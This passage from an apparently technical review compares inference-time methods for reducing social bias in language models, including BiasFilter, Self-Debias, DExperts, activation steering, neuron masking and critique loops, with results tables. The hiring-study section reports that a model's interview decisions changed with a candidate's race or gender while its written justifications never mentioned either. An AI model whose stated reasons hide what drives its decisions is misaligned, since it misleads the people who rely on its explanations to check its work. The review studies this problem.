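| Continuation: religion | 14.0 | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| Conversation: age | 19.4 | 16.5 | 19.1 |
| Conversation: gender | 12.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Conversation: race | 20.4 | 17.7 | 17.1 |
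| Conversation: religion | 16.4 | 13.1 | 12.8 |

The average score fell by 37% in continuation but only 14% in conversation. BiasFilter barely changed the score for age in conversation, where all six other methods did better. With Mistral-7B, though, the average fell more in conversation (31%) than in continuation (25%).

FairMT tests longer exchanges with 900 dialogues of six types, and a judge decides whether the answer agrees with a biased opinion. BiasFilter lowered Llama-3-8B's share of biased answers in all six types, and the average fell from 66% to 46%. The largest drop, from 89.1% to 43.6%, was in dialogues with negative feedback. Some results for other models were no better or slightly worse. In dialogues that demand a fixed format, Llama-2-7B stayed at 88.5% and Qwen2.5-3B rose from 97.6% to 100%.

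These gains are far smaller than a perfect scorer choosing among independent candidates would give. The FairMT tests used six candidates per round. In dialogues where a later question refers back to an earlier one, Llama-3-8B gave biased answers 60.6% of the time, so six independent answers would all be biased only about 5% of the time. With BiasFilter, the measured rate was 41.2%. Either the candidates for a given dialogue tended to share the same bias or the scorer often missed the better ones, and the published figures don't show which.

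BiasFilter also works with models whose weights and token probabilities are hidden, because the scorer computes its own probabilities from the text. The service only has to let the developer continue an unfinished answer. With GPT-4o, now an old model, BiasFilter lowered the CEB continuation score from 13.9 to 12.1 for race and from 10.4 to 6.7 for gender. It also lowered the average share of biased answers on FairMT from 64% to 47%. GPT-3.5 also improved on every measure reported.

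The method seems to have preserved fluency. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable, for six models on three sets of prompts. Perplexity fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but rose from 6.03 to 8.50 for Mistral-7B in continuation. Diversity, measured as the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct, never fell by more than 0.01.

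Neither measure shows whether the text still does what the user asked. In one example prompt, Person A says "I don't like 50-year-old guys" and Person B asks why. The unmodified model has Person A list complaints. With BiasFilter, Person A soon praises older men and promises not to make assumptions based on age. The result is less biased, but it would not suit a novelist writing a prejudiced character.

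The search is also slow. With eight candidates per round, the model writes 4,096 tokens to deliver 512, and both copies of the scorer must process all of them. A server can run the candidates in parallel, so the delay can be less than eight times as long. But a chatbot can't display its answer word by word as usual, because the search may still choose a different candidate in the last round.

Cheng and colleagues found the best trade-off between time and bias at about 128 tokens per segment. Shorter segments require more computation, and longer ones leave fewer points at which to select the less biased continuations. Changing the number of continuations per survivor from three to seven made little difference, although bias generally kept falling as the number rose to 20.

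### GPT-4 as both teacher and examiner

GPT-4 helped label the training pairs and then graded the CEB results, with the same instructions both times. The scorer therefore learned to predict GPT-4's ratings, and the test measured how highly GPT-4 rated the chosen texts. Some of the improvement may come from features that GPT-4 rates highly, such as an opening reminder not to generalise, rather than from less stereotyping. Only three of the six rival methods, DExperts, RLRF and ARGS, shared this advantage, because they trained on the same pairs.

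The grading scale also makes the results hard to interpret. Scores from 0 to 39 are for text that is neutral and free from prejudice, and every average in the table falls in that range. A drop from 18.3 to 12.4 could mean that a few badly biased texts disappeared, which would matter, or that many harmless texts became slightly blander. The averages don't distinguish these cases, and Cheng and colleagues report no human ratings of the final texts.

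A regard classifier provides some support that doesn't depend on GPT-4. It rated Llama-3-8B's text about the groups more favourably in seven of the eight combinations of task and group. The exception was race in the continuation task, where regard fell from 0.47 to 0.45 although GPT-4's bias score improved by nearly six points. The human check of the training pairs also makes it less likely that the scorer learned only GPT-4's quirks.

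Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, added "BiasFilter" to a model they had already trained to correct its own bias, and its average score over eight tests of fairness and reasoning fell from 81.7 to 78.6. This result is little evidence about the search method discussed here, because their appendix describes a detector that triggers a new answer or a refusal, with no search among partial texts.

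### Judging a text before it is finished

Discarding partial texts early doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model generates if the number of candidates stays the same. Eight complete texts of 512 tokens and four rounds of eight 128-token segments both total 4,096 tokens. But with early discarding, the model doesn't use tokens to finish texts that started badly.

Suppose each segment has an independent 30% chance of being biased. A text of four segments is then free of bias 24% of the time, and if the system generates eight complete texts, all eight contain some bias 11% of the time. If it instead generates eight candidates for each segment and continues from an unbiased one, it fails to produce an unbiased text in about 0.03% of cases. In TreeBoN, a search with eight candidates used 6.3% of the computation of best-of-128, yet GPT-4 preferred its answers about 55% of the time.

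Choosing between continuations depends on an early score that predicts the final one. Most reward models learn from complete answers, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) attributes their inconsistent scores on partial text to this. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a reward model rated an explanation of variance sentence by sentence. The score fell by 6.13 at the sentence introducing the formula, then rose by 4.12 when the explanation of its symbols began. A search that compared candidates between those two points could have discarded a good answer. In another test, the score of the first third of a response barely correlated with the score of the whole.

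*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports much better agreement between partial and final scores, using a different reward model. On 50 prompts, the correlation was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. But a system saves the most computation by discarding candidates early, and early scores were the least correlated with final ones.

BiasFilter tries to score partial responses accurately by using a token-by-token reward. This kind of reward helped in TreeBoN. When Qiu and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary reward model, TreeBoN's win rate over best-of-N for answers of up to 384 tokens fell from 62.2% to 51.7%. These tests measured general quality, not bias, and Qiu and colleagues still call accurate scoring of partial responses an open question.

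Where the text is cut may matter as much as the formula. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) found that an ordinary reward model scored segments more accurately than the weighted token reward did when the segments ended with a complete thought. Qiu and colleagues tried such segments on longer answers and found the correlation still very weak. BiasFilter cuts after a fixed number of tokens, even mid-sentence.

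A fixed cut is especially risky when a passage quotes a stereotype to reject it. An essay might open with the claim that women make poor executives and spend the next paragraph refuting it. If the segment ends before the refutation, the scorer rates only the stereotype. Even when both fit in one segment, the opening carries more weight. Ten tokens at positions 11 to 20 count more than four times as much as ten at positions 61 to 70. As a result, the selected essays may never mention the prejudice they were supposed to discuss.

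Discarding a continuation early is still often the right choice. Feng and colleagues forced models to begin their reasoning with a biased claim, such as that a male candidate fits better because chief executives need to be dominant. In 11.8 to 32.6% of cases the models went on to write a word such as "Wait" or "But", which can signal a reversal, yet they usually still reached a biased conclusion. However, those openings stated the bias as the model's own view, and an essay that attributes a stereotype to someone else is more likely to go on to reject it.

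Keeping four texts instead of one gives such an essay a better chance, since it only has to rank in the top half. If the prompt asks about prejudice, most candidates will probably mention a stereotype, and some of them will survive because the system compares candidates only with one another. The essay is more likely to be discarded when only one or two candidates mention a stereotype. Longer segments would leave more room for the refutation but give the system fewer chances to discard text that is actually biased.

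## Changing word probabilities and internal activations

Selecting among candidates fails when every candidate has the same bias. A system can instead make biased words less likely before the decoder chooses each word, either by changing the next-token probabilities directly or by changing the internal activations from which the model computes them. With either method, the model generates one text instead of several, although each token may take more computation.

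### Comparing the model with a biased version of itself

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) introduced an early rule of this kind. It is usually called Self-Debias, a name that Feng and colleagues later reused for an unrelated retrained model. At each step, the model computes its next-word probabilities twice, first from the text so far and then from the same text preceded by a sentence that invites bias, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". Words that the added sentence makes more likely are suspect, so the rule lowers their probabilities.

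With $p(w)$ for the ordinary probability of word $w$ and $p_b(w)$ for its probability after the biased introduction, let $\Delta(w) = p(w) - p_b(w)$. The new probability is

$$\tilde p(w) \propto \begin{cases} p(w) & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ p(w)\,e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose that after "The woman worked as a", the model gives "nurse" 20%, "teacher" 10% and "doctor" 5%. After the biased introduction, "nurse" rises to 30% and the other two fall. For "nurse", $\Delta$ is −0.1, so with $\lambda = 10$ the rule multiplies its probability by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If no other word gained, rescaling the probabilities to sum to one leaves "nurse" at 8.4%, "teacher" at 11.4% and "doctor" at 5.7%. "Teacher" is still exactly twice as likely as "doctor", because the rule never changes the balance between words that it doesn't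 suspect.

Schick and colleagues give two reasons against the simpler method of asking the model for unbiased text. First, language models of the time handled negation badly. Second, a text introduced as "not racist" is probably about race in some way, so the instruction would change the probability of nearly every word.

The rule depends on the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio, so it is weak against rare words. A slur whose probability rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, has a $\Delta$ of only −0.009. The rule then lowers the slur's probability by about 9% with $\lambda = 10$, and by only about 60% even with $\lambda = 100$.

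Schick and colleagues tested the rule on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. They counted how often Perspective gave the continuation a probability of at least 50% for each of six attributes, including threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The average fell from 39.4% to 28.8% with $\lambda = 10$ and to 17.6% with $\lambda = 100$. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at the lower setting and to 21.4 at the higher one. Human annotators read continuations of 100 prompts and found the attributes 12.7% of the time with the stronger correction, compared with 25.2% without correction. They also rated the corrected text as slightly more fluent.

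Most of those attributes are forms of toxicity, so CrowS-Pairs is a more direct test of bias. It contains pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, one more stereotyped than the other, and an unbiased model should favour the stereotyped one half the time. Self-Debias lowered the rate for RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, from 65.5% to 58.8%. Two versions of a similar model, BERT, improved by 3.3 and 3.7 points. But for sexual orientation all three models got worse, and the smaller BERT went from 67.9% to 77.4%. Schick and colleagues suggest that the pairs are one cause. One pair contrasts the claim that gay men can't be trusted with the same claim about straight men. Both sentences discriminate by sexual orientation, so Self-Debias penalises both.

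The rule also evaluates each word using only the text before it, so it often suppresses words that the text after them would show to be harmless. Correcting each additional kind of bias requires another biased introduction and another pass through the full model for every token.

### Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

A separate pair of small models can supply the signal instead. One, the expert, learns from text of the desired kind, and the other, the anti-expert, learns from biased text. For each token the system computes

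$$\text{new score} = \text{base score} + \alpha \times (\text{expert score} - \text{anti-expert score})$$

and applies the softmax function as usual. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by the ratio of its probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert, raised to the power $\alpha$, so a rare word can change as much in proportion as a common one.

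Suppose a model gives "he" a score of 2.0 and "she" a score of 1.0. If those were the only options, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. Suppose also that the expert gives them scores of 1.2 and 1.3, and the anti-expert 1.7 and 0.8. Subtracting the anti-expert's scores from the expert's gives −0.5 for "he" and +0.5 for "she". Adding these differences to the model's scores with a weight of 1 brings both words to 1.5, making them equally likely. A weight of 2 would give scores of 1.0 and 2.0, reversing the original imbalance.

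Unlike picking the top-scoring candidate, this kind of change can produce a target distribution, because a model that samples from equal probabilities will write about roughly equal numbers of men and women across many stories. Greedy decoding would undo most of the benefit. If the correction moved "he" from 73% to 51%, a greedy decoder would still choose "he" every time. The right size of shift also depends on the prompt. In the earlier engineer example, where the model started at 80% for "he" and 15% for "she", the same half-point shifts would leave "he" about twice as likely as "she". In a sentence that started out balanced, they would push "she" to 73%.

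The method comes from *DExperts* (2021), which used it to reduce toxicity and control sentiment. Generation took two to three times as long as with the base model alone. BiasFilter was later compared with DExperts and other methods, and mostly outscored them. *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Tong, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to social bias. It used two copies of GPT-2 Small to correct GPT-2 Medium, and two copies of the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 to correct the 3-billion-weight version. The anti-experts were trained on stereotyped sentences from Reddit, and the experts on the same sentences with the group or the attribute switched. About 500 sentences of each kind were enough for gender and for race, and training took around five minutes on an older type of data-centre chip.

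The table gives three of their measures before and after correction. The stereotype score is the percentage of fill-in-the-blank sentences in which the model rates the stereotyped word as more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The Hellinger distance, multiplied here by 100, measures how much the next-word probabilities differ between groups, and should be low. The last column is the percentage of cases in which the model rates either meaningful word as more likely than an irrelevant one, such as "fish".

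| Model and type of bias | Stereotype score | Hellinger distance | Meaningful word favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, gender | 65.6 → 63.1 | 13.5 → 13.0 | 93.6% → 92.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium, race | 61.4 → 50.1 | 8.7 → 9.6 | 92.4% → 90.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium, religion | 62.6 → 46.9 | 12.4 → 13.9 | 90.5% → 87.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, gender | 67.3 → 62.4 | 19.4 → 25.8 | 94.9% → 92.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, race | 63.9 → 51.4 | 10.0 → 28.3 | 92.2% → 88.3% |
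| Llama 3.2 3B, religion | 62.8 → 56.1 | 10.1 → 23.6 | 92.2% → 84.9% |

The stereotype score improved greatly for race and much less for gender. The Hellinger distance got worse in five of the six cases and nearly tripled for Llama on race. The corrected model therefore chose fewer stereotyped words but treated the groups' sentences more differently on average. Tong and colleagues consider the stereotype score the more suitable measure because its options are mostly words from harmful stereotypes. A third measure, the gap in regard between groups, shrank in all six cases. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

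In one example from Tong and colleagues, GPT-2 Small, the model to be corrected, was roughly ten times as likely to continue a sentence about someone who works in a hospital with "nurse" for a woman as for a man. The experts pushed the probabilities in the right direction. But a typical training pair sets "The woman works as a nurse" against "The woman works as a doctor", and these sentences differ only in the occupation. The correction therefore lowers the probability of "nurse" in general, when the aim was to make it equally likely for both sexes. Tong and colleagues suggest adding sentences such as "The man works as a nurse" to the expert's training. The quality of the data matters too. One of the sentences meant to counter stereotypes reads "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice".

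### Steering by subtraction

For activation steering, the developer first runs the model on contrasting examples, such as the same question with a stereotyped answer and with a neutral one, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The average for the stereotyped examples minus the average for the neutral ones gives a list of numbers $v$, called a direction or steering vector. While the model is in use, the system subtracts a multiple of it from each activation $h$:

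$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

If activations had only two numbers and averaged (4, 1) for biased examples and (2, 1) for neutral ones, $v$ would be the difference, (2, 0). Subtracting half of $v$ from an activation of (5, 3) would give (4, 3). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same and adds almost nothing to the running time.

The strength and the layer have to be found by trial. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, tried 31 strengths at each of three layers per model. It also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations, to tell biased from unbiased cases. The probes were almost perfect for three families of bias, including errors of judgment, but less accurate for social biases. The pattern across layers differed between the two models. A bias that is less distinct in the activations is probably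 also harder to subtract cleanly.

The choice of examples also matters. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) built 50 contrasting datasets for each type of bias, including race, gender, age and social class. In three models, combining several of the resulting vectors worked better than using any single one, on both a bias test and a general knowledge test.

Subtracting the vector all the time would also alter harmless answers. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a linear classifier that reads the activations during generation and estimates whether the model is about to give a biased answer. The system adds a vector that runs from biased to unbiased examples only if the classifier detects bias. Adding this vector amounts to subtracting the bias direction. The classifier works like an output filter applied earlier, except that a false alarm changes the answer slightly instead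 of blocking it. If the classifier misses the bias, the answer stays biased.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six models and reported better results than rival methods in question answering and open-ended writing. But both the detector and the vector came from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which was also the main test. Many BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer them. One might mention an old man and his grandson and ask which of them struggled with a phone. The right answer is "unknown", so a vector built from such questions might partly encode a general readiness to give that answer. That would raise the score on BBQ but be of little use in a short story.

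Steering has also been tested outside BBQ, on dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how strongly six models favoured Standard American English. Steering reduced a measure based on token probabilities by 7 to 21%, compared with 3 to 10% for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, and it also outperformed prompting on every measure of bias. Much of the bias remained, however, and the steered models continued African American English text in the same dialect only 50 to 66% of the time.

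### Masking neurons during a conversation

A neuron is a unit that produces one number in a layer's activations. Developers can prune the neurons that contribute most to biased answers by permanently setting their output to zero, but those neurons may carry useful information in other conversations. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) made the pruning temporary in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*.

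The system has a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo with some help from Claude, score the conversation for bias. It then traces the score back through the model to find the neurons that contributed most, some because of the latest message and others because of earlier ones. It uses paired questions to test whether the biased idea has persisted over the conversation. Finally, it multiplies the output of the selected neurons by a factor below one while the model writes its reply. Their influence is meant to return when the bias is gone. But in the printed formula, the factor rises with the bias score, so the neurons are damped less when the bias is stronger. Anyone who rebuilds the method should check the published code first.

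The main tests used Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. On a questionnaire about political leanings in six languages, masking gave the lowest bias score for both models in every language. For Mistral, it lowered the score from 46.7 to 17.3 in English and from 75.8 to 31.0 in Pashto, where permanent pruning reached only 54.3 and steering vectors 66.8. On BBQ, masking was best in eight of twelve combinations of model and group. One exception was race with Mistral, where steering vectors lowered the score from 45.9 to 19.8 and masking lowered it only to 28.7. Steering was less predictable than masking. It raised DeepSeek's bias score for religion from 33.7 to 48.9, while masking lowered it to 21.8.

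In longer conversations, the unmodified models became more biased with each turn, and masking slowed the increase. Most other methods ignore this case because they treat each answer separately. Nadeem and colleagues describe the overhead per token as small, but scoring each turn with an outside judge and tracing the result through every layer would add a delay. The final test also used GPT-3.5 to help grade the conversations, so the system may have learned to suppress what GPT-3.5 flags as biased. BiasFilter has the same problem with GPT-4. Two people checked a fifth of the examples, and their agreement on the conversations was substantial.

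### Hiring decisions under realistic conditions

The most informative comparison between instructions and internal edits concerns job applications. Earlier studies had found that adding a sentence or two against discrimination to the prompt removed racial and gender bias from simple hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt was more like one a company might write.

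Researchers took 111 real résumés from information technology and gave each to a language model several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. The researchers measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. Two also explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups.

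These instructions worked in the simple version, where the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, rose to between 6 and 9 points. The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and instruction.

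Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The praise for varied backgrounds on Meta's page doesn't seem to explain this, because the gap stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted those passages, and it also appeared with material from Palantir. The direction of the gap fits Törnberg's finding about Arab names and may likewise be an over-correction from training.

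Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt added that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. A developer who tested only the first prompt would not have known that making the job more selective would bring the gap back.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations by keyword and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any justification. They examined Claude 4 Sonnet most closely. In one setting, it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned that identity. In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same military career. The model accepted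 her, describing her skills as transferable, but rejected him partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would pass a check on its own. The bias is a pattern across many decisions, and only comparing matched résumés revealed it.

For the internal edit, the researchers used four models with downloadable weights. They recorded activations for short invented scenarios in which a person's race or gender varied, and computed one direction for each attribute. These directions separate groups of people, whereas the vectors in *FairSteer* separate biased from unbiased answers, so subtracting a fixed amount would not help here. It would move male and female candidates equally and leave the gap between them. Karvonen and Marks instead moved everyone to the same point. With $u$ for a direction of length one, $h \cdot u$ for the position of an activation along it,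 and $b$ for the midpoint between the two groups' average positions, the edit is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u$$

If male candidates average 5 along the gender direction and female candidates average 1, the system moves every résumé to the midpoint, 3. A résumé at 4.6 moves down by 1.6 and one at 0.8 moves up by 2.2, so this direction no longer distinguishes them. The system makes this change for race and for gender at every token and in every layer. A simpler edit sets the position to zero, which in this example is a value neither group normally has. In early trials, this simpler edit damaged the two Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

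With the midpoint edit, the gaps in the realistic tests were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that had no names and hinted at race only through membership of a college alumni group. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory. Before the edit, models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A direction computed from unrelated scenarios about race shrank this gap, which suggests that the models inferred race from the college. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because colleges also differ in prestige. Deleting names from applications, a common precaution, would have left this bias in place.

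The table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last two columns give the share of all candidates the model would interview.

| Model | MMLU | Interviewed, simple prompt | Interviewed, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
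| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's rate. The largest average racial gap among these models was 11 points, so raising the rate for white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would lift the overall rate by at most 5.5 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size would add at most another 5.5. The edit apparently made this model more lenient towards everyone, so a company that adopted it would have to reset its hiring standard.

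The study covers two racial groups, two genders and one occupation, without detailed job descriptions. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models. The finding that the instructions are unreliable is more lasting, because a bias that appears or disappears depending on a company's description is hard to rule out by testing a few prompts.

### Access, fluency and side effects

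Karvonen and Marks could only prompt the three commercial models, because editing activations requires the weights. Self-Debias and expert decoding work without the weights but need token probabilities. The experts must also share the main model's vocabulary, so GPT-2 experts can't correct a Llama model. In practice, these methods are available to companies that run downloadable models and to the developers of closed models.

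*Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes Anthropic's test of its own model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used features, which are directions that an automatic method had found and labelled by the kind of text in which they were active. They tried 29 features related to social bias and politics at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Outside that range, its accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The limits were the same for all 29 features, which makes them easier to stay within, but they may be different in another model.

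Within the safe range, adjusting some features reduced bias. Raising one labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the BBQ score for age bias by 17% and for disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. Other features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the model's answers on immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. People can also use steering to make a model more biased.

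Directions overlap in this way because the model learned them from text in which the subjects overlap. Checking how similar two directions are gives developers only limited warning of side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested this for 67 behaviours in three models and found that similarity explained at most 23% of the side effects. Often, steering towards one behaviour strengthened a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Another forecasting method in the paper was much better at predicting which behaviours would change and whether they would strengthen or weaken.

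Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to prevent the damage instead. Ordinary steering makes the smallest possible change to the activation, which treats changes in all other directions as equally harmful. Their method uses a sample of the model's activations to estimate which directions the model relies on most, then disturbs those less while reaching the same position along the target direction. This reduced the loss of performance on unrelated tasks. However, the method protects whatever the model normally uses, so if the model uses gender to guess age or occupation, the developer still has to look for that link and measure it.

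## Criticising and rewriting text

Reweighting and steering make biased words less likely without giving the model a reason for the change, while a rewriting loop provides one in plain words. For example, a model might draft a reference for an engineer that says "Emily is a warm colleague who keeps everyone's spirits up." A critic, which can be the same model or another one, flags this sentence and generates an explanation that it praises a female engineer's manner and leaves out her engineering. The model then revises the draft with this explanation in its prompt, perhaps by describing projects that the user mentioned, and the critic checks the new version. The loop ends when a draft passes or after a fixed number of rounds.

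The critiques and rewrites are ordinary text, so a developer doesn't need access to the model's weights or token probabilities. But each reply takes several model calls, and the loop can't fix a problem that the critic doesn't detect.

### Explanation and reprompting

The simplest version uses one model and one extra instruction. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, tried two such instructions with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 15,556 of BBQ's unanswerable questions, for which the right answer is "unknown". In one of these questions, a tutor has an African American student and a Caucasian student, and the model has to say which one wants an A and which one just wants to pass.

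In self-debiasing by explanation, the model first explains which answers rely on invalid assumptions and then chooses an answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 originally picked the Caucasian student as the one hoping for an A. When prompted to explain first, it wrote that the question wrongly linked race to academic ambition, and then answered that nobody could tell. In self-debiasing by reprompting, the model answers first and is then instructed to remove bias from its answer by answering again.

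Gallegos and colleagues measured bias as the share of all answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. This score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 with explanation and to 0.023 with reprompting. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the score. Combined with the accuracy figures, the scores imply that stereotyped answers fell from about 22% of the total to 10% with explanation and 9% with reprompting, so the two methods are closer than their scores suggest. Explanation produced slightly more right answers (85.1%) than reprompting (84.3%), both up from 68.7%.

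A second attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Reprompting corrected 19.5% of all answers but turned another 3.9% from right to wrong. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens as a single answer, and explanation used about 2.7 times as many.

Answers to these questions are easy to correct because the right one is among the options. Gallegos and colleagues also describe a harder case. When a male data engineer asked what to focus on, GPT-3.5 suggested data modelling, cloud computing and other technical subjects. For a female data engineer, the list began with "technical skills" and "soft skills". Either list is reasonable advice, so a critic given only one of them would find little wrong with it.

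### A separate critic

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) tested a cycle of criticism and revision in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*. The model gives an answer and its reasoning, and a critic awards one point each for coherent logic, for considering all the relevant information, and for relying only on the given facts rather than stereotypes. The model revises its answer until it earns all three points or has made three revisions.

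On 2,118 BBQ questions of the same unanswerable kind, GPT-4o-mini started at 77.9% accuracy and reached 90.1% after criticising its own answers in the same conversation. Accuracy rose to 93.5% when the critic was a second copy of GPT-4o-mini that didn't share the conversation, and to 94.8% when it was Llama 3 70B. With GPT-3.5 as the critic, accuracy reached only 80.6%, because this more biased model missed most of the wrong answers.

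In one question, a Hindu person and a Mormon person tour a farm, and the model must choose who was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu person. In the same conversation, it gave this answer three points out of three and described it as free of stereotypes. A second copy of the model gave it zero, pointing out that the text contained nothing about either person's intentions. A model that has just argued for an answer seems to judge it poorly. GPT-3.5 flagged only 18% of its own wrong answers, while Llama 3 flagged 91% of them. With Llama 3's criticism, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 92.6%, so even a weak model can use good criticism to improve its answers.

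Anantaprayoon and colleagues also tried simply asking the model to avoid stereotypes, without written reasoning or a loop, which takes much less computation. This brought GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 91.1%, slightly higher than the loop achieved when the model criticised itself without that request. The loop is easier to justify when a separate model is the critic. With both the request and Llama 3 as critic, accuracy reached 95.3%.

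### Selection, revision and self-audit on four models

Raheem compared selection with two kinds of rewriting, applying each to one word at a time. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for all three and scored each word for fairness and fluency from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

In selection, the model proposes eight words and the system keeps the one with the best combined score. In judge-led revision, the judge explains what is wrong with a word, such as that it implies surgeons must be male, and the model proposes another. This repeats until the fairness score reaches 0.8, for at most five rounds. In self-audit, the model checks its own word against eight written principles, such as not reinforcing gender stereotypes about roles, and revises the word if it finds a violation. Raheem presents self-audit as an alternative that needs no judge, but in the tests the judge's score still decided whether each revision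 replaced the previous word.

The main test had 200 fill-in-the-blank sentences, half in English and half in Urdu. They covered gender, race, religion, disability, age, appearance, class and nationality. The table shows the average fairness scores.

| Model and language | Unmodified | Selection | Revision | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.916 | 0.759 |
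| GPT-4o-mini, Urdu | 0.614 | 0.775 | 0.915 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.920 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Urdu | 0.584 | 0.604 | 0.836 | 0.599 |
| Gemma 3 4B, English | 0.527 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Urdu | 0.621 | 0.625 | 0.902 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, English | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.883 | 0.653 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Urdu | 0.592 | 0.613 | 0.888 | 0.704 |

Revision ranked first in every row. It also improved fluency every time, with the largest gain for Qwen in Urdu, from 0.54 to 0.91. Self-audit depends on how well a model follows instructions, and it barely helped Llama.

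Selection made all three small models slightly less fair in English. Raheem attributes this to the models' nearly identical candidates, but identical candidates should leave the score unchanged. Llama's fluency also fell, from 0.960 to 0.938. Picking the best of eight words shouldn't lower both average fairness and average fluency unless the original word was often missing from the eight or the judge's scores varied from one call to the next. With only 100 sentences, a drop of 0.036 in fairness may also be noise. Selection might do better in a system with access to token probabilities, because the eight most probable tokens always differ from one another.

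Raheem then had the models continue ten English prompts for 20 words each, correcting every word as they wrote. With revision and self-audit, GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to between 0.64 and 0.65, and its fluency stayed above 0.78. The small models' text became much less fluent, with Llama's fluency score dropping as low as 0.14 under selection. Raheem argues that stopping at each word prevents a weak model from planning a sentence, and that a critic should look at whole sentences or paragraphs instead.

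GPT-4o-mini's results differed widely between subjects. Raheem reports that revision and self-audit brought the three gender prompts to 1.0. Given the overall average, the other seven prompts must have averaged only about 0.5. Disability and religion were the most resistant, and in the fill-in test the weakest categories were class and disability. Raheem suspects that the judge criticises gender stereotypes more reliably because it is more familiar with them.

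The prompts may also be part of the problem. One describes a young Black man in a hoodie entering an expensive shop and ends just as the security guard reacts. A continuation in which the guard follows him around could be a realistic story about prejudice, but the judge might well mark it as biased.

### Counting the cost, and a gate to reduce it

Raheem counts the passes through the generator and the judge separately, because the generator might run on a phone and the judge in a data centre. The table shows the passes per word for GPT-4o-mini in the open-ended test.

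| Method | Generator passes | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
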